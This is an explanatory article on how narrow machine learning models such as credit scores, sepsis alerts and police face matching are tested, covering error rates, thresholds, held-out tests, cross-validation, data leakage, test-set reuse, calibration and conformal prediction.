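# How narrow, task-specific machine learning models are tested for reliability and fairness

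## What a narrow model is and what testing one involves

A narrow, or task-specific, machine learning model is a program that turns one defined kind of input into one defined kind of output, using a rule that an algorithm fitted to data rather than one a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and police forces to match photographs of faces. By contrast, people can use general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, for many tasks that their training didn't specifically cover. Testing a narrow model means running it on cases whose true outcomes the tester knows, counting the mistakes, and working out what they imply for the people who will use the model or be affected by its decisions.

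Mathematically, the model is a function. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses X for the recorded facts about a case, Y for the unknown outcome, and f(X) for the model's guess at Y. The function need not come from machine learning. One of the chapter's examples is the body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A clinic that treats everyone with a body mass index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using a simple narrow predictor, though probably not a very accurate one.

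Most narrow models in use come from supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples, which are past cases that pair an input with the right output. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) define task-specific AI partly by an intended task that the developer can express as a specific set of training data. They argue that a fixed task also lets evaluators run targeted, well-scoped and reproducible tests.

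### Three cases

Lenders in the United States want to know which borrowers will stop paying. Predicting this with an algorithm requires an exact definition, and the credit-scoring industry defines default as being 90 days or more past due on any debt within the next eight quarters. *Credit Scores* (2024), an economics paper on how well conventional scores perform, describes a machine learning model with the same target, which is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. The model takes 79 features of a consumer's credit report, including the length of the credit history and the mix of loan types, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of default. The base rate, or share of consumers in default, was 18.4% in the paper's sample.

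The sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. Every 15 minutes, it gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 based on age, vital signs, laboratory values, medication and other entries in the patient's record. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025. The target is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and evidence of organ dysfunction.

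Face matching has the same basic structure. The input is a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe. The software compares it with a database of reference photographs and returns the closest ones, each with a similarity score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test, using about 180,000 reference images, of the product that runs such searches in the UK's Police National Database. The unknown outcome is whether the database contains a photograph of the person in the probe. This is already settled when the search is run, but the police don't know the answer.

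### From labelled examples to a flag

The first step is to get labels, which takes some care. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the company builds the best-known US credit score. FICO takes a consumer's credit file at two dates, 24 months apart. The earlier file supplies the inputs, and the later one shows whether the consumer was a good or bad payer. The training data leaves out people who had no repayments to observe between those dates, which excludes most consumers of some kinds. Among those whose files held only negative entries, such as debts in collection, and no earlier credit account, only 18.8% had enough of a record to label. FICO suspects that lenders had chosen this minority for reasons other than their credit files, such as a high income, so a score built on them could make the remaining 81.2% look safer than they are.

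Training then adjusts the function until its outputs fit the labels closely, as measured by a number called the loss. A common choice is squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the label (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment) and the model's output. If the model gives an applicant 0.3, that applicant adds 0.49 to the total loss if they default and 0.09 if they repay. The algorithm searches for the function with the smallest total.

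The model outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a case. If a false alarm and a missed case are equally harmful, the best threshold is a probability of one half, as *Classification* shows. They are rarely equally harmful. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Suppose the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of the same surgery on a benign one. If p is the probability of malignancy, operating is worthwhile when 9p exceeds 1 − p, which means when p is above 10%.

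Weighing the harms differently gives a different threshold. Clinicians from different countries put the defensible range for ADNEX at 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two. Choosing between them is a medical judgement about harms that more data on the model would not settle.

The face-matching test gives a clear picture of what a change of threshold does:

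| Face-match threshold | People missed, per 1,000 searches for someone in the database | False matches, per 1,000 searches for someone who is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more people per thousand searches and multiplies the false matches by twelve. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the software with no threshold, it ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. That is the easier task, however, and without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database can only return wrong people.

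These figures would mean little if they came from the training examples, since a flexible enough function can store the answers. Testers therefore keep some labelled cases out of training and measure the model on those, which is called a held-out test. Often the test data must come from a later period than the training data. In *Credit Scores*, the model that makes predictions for the second quarter of 2008 was trained on data for the second quarter of 2006, because it takes eight quarters to find out who defaulted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained a local version of the sepsis model on about 250,000 hospital encounters from early 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals, and tested it on 198,494 others from the spring and summer of 2024. During the test, the software computed scores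 in the background, and no clinician saw them.

### The error measures, with one worked example

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 loan applicants, 700 would default if they got the money. A model flags 700 applicants as likely defaulters and is right about 420 of them. It therefore wrongly flags 280 applicants, misses 280 defaulters, and correctly leaves 1,020 applicants unflagged.

| | Will default | Will repay | Total |
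|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 280 | 1,020 | 1,300 |
| Total | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. Here the model gets 1,440 of 2,000 cases right (420 plus 1,020), so its accuracy is 72%.

The true positive rate is the share of people who will default that the model flags, which is 420 out of 700, or 60%. Medical papers call this sensitivity, and machine learning papers often call it recall. The false positive rate is the share of people who will repay that the model wrongly flags, which is 280 out of 1,300, or about 21.5%.

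Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flagged people who will default. Here, 420 of the 700 flagged people will default, so the precision is 60%.

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value agree in this example only because the model flags exactly as many people as will default. Lowering the threshold so that the model flags 1,000 applicants, 500 of them correctly, raises the true positive rate to 71% and the false positive rate to 38%, but reduces the positive predictive value to 50%. A lender worried about bad debts may like the new threshold, but an applicant who would have repaid has good reason to object, because the model is now more likely to flag them wrongly.

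All of these numbers depend on the chosen threshold, but the AUC, or "area under the curve", does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every defaulter ranks above every repayer. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The loan example gives only one point on such a curve, with a false positive rate of 21.5% and a true positive rate of 60%, so it is not enough to determine an AUC. In *Credit Scores*, the conventional score had an average AUC of about 85% and the machine learning model about 91%, so the newer model ranked about six more pairs in every hundred correctly.

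The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but it would put even a woman at extreme risk of cancer below the threshold for surgery. They also argue that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because the measure ignores how harmful each kind of error is.

### Why accuracy misleads when the outcome is rare

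Accuracy is a tolerable summary of the loan model's performance. A rule that flags nobody would score 65%, because it would be right about the 1,300 repayers, and the model's 72% at least improves on that.

If only 100 of the 2,000 applicants default, and the true positive rate stays at 60% and the false positive rate at 21.5%, the model flags 60 of the defaulters and about 409 of the 1,900 people who would repay. Its accuracy rises to about 78%, but a rule that flags nobody would be 95% accurate. Its positive predictive value falls from 60% to about 13% because false alarms now far outnumber the defaulters it flags.

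Dutta and colleagues studied a sepsis model on a set of encounters, 2.9% of which involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. At a threshold of 9 on a scale of 100, the model flagged 82.4% of the encounters with sepsis and 19.3% of the rest, for an accuracy of about 81%. A system that never raised an alert would have been about 97% accurate but would have missed all 5,832 cases. The model's positive predictive value was 11.4%, so staff would have to evaluate nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis.

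Even the choice of 9 is disputable. It is one of several thresholds that Dutta and colleagues report, and it comes from a statistical rule that balances the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Van Calster and colleagues object to such rules for weighting the two rates equally, which is almost never right in medicine.

The sepsis model also had an AUC of 0.89, which sounds far better than 11.4%. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUC measures ranking and that the rarity of the outcome is a separate matter. They therefore reject the conclusion some researchers draw from such contrasts, that the AUC overstates performance when the outcome is rare and should not be used there. The sepsis figures support their argument. Both are correct, and a hospital also needs the 11.4% figure to plan its staffing.

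### Several questions in one

The question of whether a model works therefore has to be split into several questions. The narrowest is how many errors of each type the model makes on new cases like the ones it learned from, and testers can answer it with the measures above.

A user at a bedside wants to know which outputs to distrust. The sepsis score helps little with this, because a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

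The table above does not show whom the errors affect. The 280 creditworthy applicants who were flagged might be a cross-section of all applicants, or most of them might belong to one ethnic group.

A model's performance can also change over time. The AUC of the conventional credit score fell notably during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when lenders presumably needed the score most.

The last question is whether the model was given the right task. In *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook for software engineers, Kästner (2025) observes that developers turn to machine learning because they cannot specify exactly what the correct output is for each input. They rely instead on labels, which someone has to choose. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of sepsis scores with three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases among the same patients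 ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

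## What accuracy on held-out data does and does not guarantee

A bank or hospital needs to know how a model will perform on future cases, but a held-out test covers only past ones. The test cases can stand in for future cases if they are independent random draws from the population on which people will use the model, and if nobody used them to train or choose the model. Under these conditions, the share of test cases the model gets wrong is a fair estimate of the share it will get wrong in future.

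The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so testers can apply it to a body mass index cut-off or to a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers.

### How close the estimate is

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, supplies the margin of error. It appears in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) in the following form, where n is the number of test cases, τ is the margin, and the true error is the model's error rate over the whole population:

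P(|test error − true error| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence gives τ = √(ln 40 / (2n)), or roughly √(1.84 / n).

With 2,000 test cases, τ is 0.030, or 3 percentage points. If the 2,000 loan applicants in the earlier example were a proper test set, the model's measured accuracy of 72% would put its true accuracy between 69% and 75%. The 95% describes the procedure. If testers drew many such test sets, at most one in twenty would give an estimate off by more than 3 points.

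The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Only the cases used to compute a measure count toward n. In the loan example, the true positive rate is computed from the 700 defaulters, which widens its margin to about 5 points. With 60 cases from a subgroup, the margin is 17.5 points, so a measured accuracy of 80% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 62.5% to 97.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it has to hold for every possible error rate. The usual textbook approximation gives about 10 points for the same 60 cases, which is still too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

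### Cross-validation

Setting aside 2,000 labelled cases is expensive when a hospital has only 1,000. Cross-validation lets every case serve for both training and testing, though never for both at once. The k-fold version works like this:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into k equal groups, or folds. Common choices for k are 5 and 10.
2. Set one fold aside, train a model on the rest, and record its errors on the fold set aside.
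3. Do the same for each of the other folds, training a new model from scratch every time.
4. Average the errors over all the cases.

In ten-fold cross-validation with 1,000 cases, each model trains on 900 cases and predicts outcomes for the other 100. The developer then usually trains a final model on all 1,000.

*Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) is usually cited as the origin of cross-validation, though it reports that researchers were splitting samples at random by 1931. Stone's version leaves out one case at a time, so k equals the number of cases. Stone took this technique from the statisticians Mosteller and Tukey, who had written that it "squeezes the data almost dry", and used it to choose a predictor as well as to assess one. A score used to choose a predictor can't also assess it fairly, so Stone prescribed a second layer of cross-validation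 around the first. Stone disliked the word "validation" for its "ring of excessive confidence" and preferred "assessment".

Cross-validation never tests the final model, so it isn't obvious which model's error the average across folds describes. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the method estimates the average error of models trained on other samples of the same size better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. That average is useful to a researcher comparing training methods, but a hospital about to install one particular model would rather know that model's error.

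The error bars are a bigger problem. The k models share most of their training data, so their errors are correlated, but the usual formula treats them as independent. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) held out half of each of about 1,800 real datasets and ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half. Nominal 95% intervals contained the AUC measured on the held-out half only about 55% of the time. Part of that shortfall comes from estimating a spread from five numbers, and the standard correction for this raised coverage to 70%.

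O'Connell and Speiser (2026) proved in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that k-fold cross-validation has the lowest first-order variance of any scheme that trains on the same share of the data, because it uses every case equally often.

### When the answers leak into training

The premise that the model had no access to the test cases is harder to satisfy than it sounds, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They define data leakage as a relationship between inputs and target that exists only because of how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship inflates the test score but is absent when the model is put to use.

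Some leaks are crude, such as having no test set or leaving copies of the same record in both the training and test data. Spotting others requires knowledge of the subject. One study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In another, the model was meant to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of their tissue, but the training and test data included images of the same patients.

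Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers in which researchers had examined work in their own fields. The papers reported leakage in all 17 fields they covered, affecting 294 studies. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list the two maintain at Princeton University, included 648 studies in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024. The worst entry is for law, where a review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These totals don't give a rate for science as a whole, because they depend on which fields have audited themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

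They did check the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Of the 124 papers they found, 12 made predictions, tested them on separate data and shared everything needed to rerun the analysis. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four reported that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs. In three of the four, the researchers had mishandled missing values. One team had filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two others had misused a dataset with the gaps already filled. The fourth paper used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Correcting the errors eliminated the complex models' advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the other.

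Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them tested its model on data containing only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUC was 0.85, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimated its 95% confidence interval at 0.66 to 0.95.

How much a leak matters depends on its kind. Roth introduced one error at a time into otherwise clean analyses of 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the inputs using the test cases as well as the training cases, a mistake that textbooks warn against, changed the AUC by less than 0.001 on average, which is unsurprising because rescaling reveals nothing about the labels. Replacing each category with its average outcome, computed with the test labels included, added 0.021. Copying test cases into the training data could add more than 0.07. None of Roth's experiments isolates the effect of filling in missing values, the step that went wrong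 in most of the civil war papers, so they don't show that careless data preparation is harmless.

### Using the test set more than once

Testing many models on the same data can still give reliable estimates if the tester fixes the list of models in advance. For a list of 1,000 models, the chance that any of the estimates is badly off is at most 1,000 times the chance for one. With 2,000 test cases, the margin of error is 3 points for a single model and about 5 points for the whole list. This guarantee no longer holds when the results of earlier tests shape later models, because the list then depends on the test data.

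Dwork and colleagues showed how much using held-out data to build a model can inflate its measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 attributes, and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a model that took a vote based on the 500 strongest. The model was over 63% accurate on the held-out set. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 cases is 1.4 points, but the estimate was off by 13 points because the analyst had used the held-out labels to build the model.

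Their remedy is software that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If the training and held-out results differ by less than a threshold, the software only confirms the training result. Otherwise, it releases the held-out result with random noise added. In the coin-toss experiment, this stopped the analyst from fitting the held-out set.

Image recognition researchers had spent most of a decade tuning their models on the same public test sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most heavily used collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original selection and labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new ImageNet test has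 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one point, so chance can't explain drops this large.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results from Recht and colleagues show:

| Model | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on new test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
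| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Models that scored higher on the old tests lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If years of tuning on the old tests had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concluded that reusing the old tests was an unlikely cause, but conceded that they couldn't rule out a loss that affected every model equally. Roth nevertheless cites the same drops as evidence that reuse had inflated the old scores.

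Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, paid workers look at candidate photographs and pick those that show a given object, and the share of workers who pick each photograph varies. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new test, all correctly labelled and from the same source. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version whose images had been picked by an average of 73% of workers, fell by 3.2 points on the version at 85%, and rose by 2.1 points on the version at 93%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the new images to the old. Correcting for it left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

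Other evidence suggests that ordinary reuse of a test set does modest harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, where entrants check their progress against one test set for months and a second, used once, decides the result. It found little sign that entrants had fitted their models to the first set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose training settings by test score, using 36,000 models. This inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. Only 2 of 40 models changed rank when all were tuned this way, but when a model was tuned this way and its rivals weren't, 18 of 40 moved up. A score tuned on the test set therefore still can't be usefully compared with one that wasn't.

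Choosing the best of several results inflates scores more when the test set is small. When Roth trained models from ten random starting points and reported the best result, this added 0.137 to the AUC with samples of 50 cases and 0.005 with samples of 10,000. Entrants can also inflate their scores deliberately. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes attacks on four language-model benchmarks that rank entries by a single score. Nearly half the time, the attacks produced a winner that did not come first on fresh data. When the benchmark gave feedback on several criteria, this happened 95% of the time.

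### Who is in the test set

The ImageNet replication turned out to be mostly a test of the assumption that test cases come from the population where the model will be used. The team had the original instructions and tried to copy the original population of images, but models' accuracy was still at least 11 percentage points lower on the new images. Someone moving a model from one hospital to another has usually controlled for far fewer differences between the populations.

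A random split can't reveal this kind of gap, because the test set will have the same gap as the training set. For example, if FICO tested a score only on the consumers it could label, the score could look sound however badly it performed on the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar fault in an autism diagnosis study that left out borderline cases. Clinics have to assess those cases too, and they are often the hardest to diagnose.

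Dependence between test cases is harder to notice. If a test set holds 2,000 scans from 100 patients, and a model tends to get either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test contains closer to 100 independent cases than 2,000. The margin of error is then nearly 14 percentage points instead of 3.

### An average, and only for the same population

Suppose every premise holds. The tester has drawn 2,000 independent cases from the right population, kept them out of training, and tested the model on them only once. The model gets 108 wrong, so its accuracy is 94.6%, give or take 3 points.

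A model can achieve that result and still fail half the time on some group of people. If the group makes up 3% of the population, the test set will include about 60 of its members, and 30 errors among them will add only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Breaking the results down by group would reveal the problem if the tester thought to look at that group, but the margin of error would be 17.5 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 2,000 members of the group. Finding that many by random sampling would take almost 70,000 cases, so it is much more efficient to seek out the group directly.

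The average also doesn't show whether a particular patient is one of the 5.4%. Two models with the same average can make their mistakes on different people, or behave differently in new conditions. The margin of 3 points applies only to the population that supplied the test cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives no margin for a different hospital, or for the same hospital after its patients or equipment have changed.

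## Calibration, uncertainty and knowing when a model will err

A model's error rate is different from how predictable its errors are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5% on roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. One system fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger with a map and a weather forecast can tell when not to use them. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern. The paper argues that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is preferable.

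Few users of a sepsis or credit model could identify in advance where it will fail like this. They usually have the model's confidence scores instead, which help only if they match how often its predictions are correct.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. With Y = 1 for a default and Y = 0 for a repayment, the condition is

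P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every probability p that the model gives.

If a calibrated model gives a group of loan applicants a 20% chance of default, about a fifth of them will default. Calibration is measured across everyone with the same score, so a model can be calibrated for a whole population but not for one ethnic group within it. Some researchers therefore treat calibration within groups as a criterion of fairness.

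Calibration is also separate from ranking, which the AUC measures. Take the 2,000 loan applicants from the earlier example, 700 of whom would default. Model A assigns a default probability of 0.10 to every future defaulter and 0.05 to every future repayer. It ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because everyone in its "10%" group defaults. Model B assigns all 2,000 applicants the base rate, 0.35, so it is calibrated but doesn't help a lender tell them apart. Model C assigns 0.60 to the 700 applicants flagged in the earlier example and 0.215 to the other 1,300. These are the true shares of defaulters in the two groups, so Model C is calibrated and also separates higher-risk applicants from lower-risk ones.

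The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the squared loss from training, averaged over the test cases:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. To see where a score comes from, a tester can group the cases by stated probability. If group k has nₖ cases, a stated probability of pₖ and an observed share of positives oₖ, and o is the overall base rate, then

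Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how well the model separates cases into groups with different outcomes, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate and is 0.228 for all three models.

| Model | AUC | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
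|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: perfect ranking, wrong probabilities | 1.00 | 0.285 | 0.228 | 0.285 |
| B: base rate for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.228 |
| C: two calibrated groups | 0.69 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.194 |

The perfect ranker has the worst Brier score of the three models, but it is the easiest to correct. After checking it against past cases, a user can replace 0.10 with 1 and 0.05 with 0, which reduces its score to zero. Replacing values this way can't help model B, because it gives everyone the same number.

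### The trouble with bins

Most models rarely give two people the same probability. If every case has its own score, each group in the Brier score decomposition contains one person, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. Testers therefore put neighbouring scores into bins, so the decomposition describes a version of the model with rounded scores.

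The most common summary of calibration, expected calibration error or ECE, also relies on bins. For each bin, the tester takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |observed frequencyₖ − average stated probabilityₖ|

Suppose a model gives 100 people a probability of 0.6 and another 100 a probability of 0.8, but 80 of the first group and 60 of the second turn out positive. If a bin boundary at 0.7 separates the two groups, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. If a single bin from 0.5 to 1 holds both groups, the average predicted probability and the observed frequency are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero.

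Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. When a bin holds only a few cases, the observed frequency can differ from the predicted probabilities by chance alone, so even a perfectly calibrated model looks miscalibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test cases. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, instead used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes, so that the data determine the bins rather than the tester.

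ECE gives model B a good score whatever bins are used. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ranked 21 models on a standard collection of tabular datasets, using a measure from the same family as ECE. The model that predicted the base rate for every case had the best average rank.

### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made calibration a prominent concern in deep learning by comparing old and new image classifiers. It tested them on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was much more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and its confidence was well above its accuracy.

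Guo and colleagues suggested an explanation for overconfidence but did not claim to have shown the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by assigning higher probabilities to its predictions. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. A classifier first computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each category k, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

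probability of category k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. To recalibrate a trained network, the developer changes only T, choosing the value that makes the network's probabilities best fit a set of held-out labelled cases. If the logits for three categories are 4, 2 and 0, the top category gets 87% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. The order of the categories stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

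*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on ImageNet rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling still worked, reducing the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older model.

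But on heavily corrupted images, the correction could make calibration worse. For the EVA model, it increased the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.034 at the worst level of corruption. Hekler and colleagues observe that corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which had partly offset the newer models' underconfidence before the correction. Their ImageNet results also didn't carry over to four sets of medical images, so a hospital has to check calibration on its own scans and keep checking while the model is in use.

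Recalibration often achieves little for models of tabular data, such as credit records. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 pairings of a model with a dataset. It judged each method by how much it improved the Brier score, because a method could nearly eliminate calibration error by predicting the base rate for everyone. On older tabular models, the best methods beat a randomly chosen competitor about 60% of the time, while leaving the model unchanged did so about 50% of the time. On image classifiers, leaving the model unchanged beat a randomly chosen competitor less than 20% of the time. Methods that sort scores into bins did well on expected calibration error but often made the predictions worse overall.

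Manokhin and Grønhaug's results on tabular data are similar. Platt scaling, a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling, improved a standard measure of probability forecasts in 49.8% of their trials, and beta calibration did so in 67.1%. Some of the strongest models seldom benefited, perhaps partly because each method used labelled cases that could have gone into training.

### Conformal prediction

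Recalibrated probabilities come with no guarantee for the next case. Conformal prediction provides one by giving a set of diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis. The set contains the right diagnosis with a probability the user chooses, even if the model is poor.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. The method starts with a trained model and n labelled calibration cases not used in training. The user picks a tolerable error rate α.

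1. For each calibration case, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
3. For a new case, put every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q into the prediction set.

Suppose a model classifies skin lesions as mole, melanoma or keratosis, and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. In nine calibration cases, the model's probabilities for the correct diagnosis were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Since k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.70, and the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

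The model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.53 for mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.12 for keratosis, so the prediction set is mole and melanoma. For a patient with 0.92 for mole, the set contains only mole. Lowering the allowed error rate to 10% makes k = 9 and q = 0.90, and the first patient's set grows to all three diagnoses. An error rate of 5% would need a tenth calibration score, which doesn't exist, so the method must include every diagnosis for every patient.

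The proof of the guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption.

Because the model was fixed beforehand, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new case's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when all the scores are sorted. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than q, which means it is in one of the first k positions. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the example, the probability is 8/10.

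Nothing in the argument requires a good model. A bad one satisfies the guarantee with large sets that tell the doctor little.

### A guarantee on average

The 80% coverage, meaning the share of prediction sets that contain the truth, is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. With only nine calibration cases, there is about a one-in-eight chance that long-run coverage will be below 65%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

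Coverage is an average over all patients, and more data doesn't change that. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%.

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains why no method can give a useful one without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously and the model predicts a number, any method that guarantees coverage for each individual input must produce intervals of infinite average length. A sample almost never includes anyone identical to the new patient, so the data cannot rule out that this patient is an exception.

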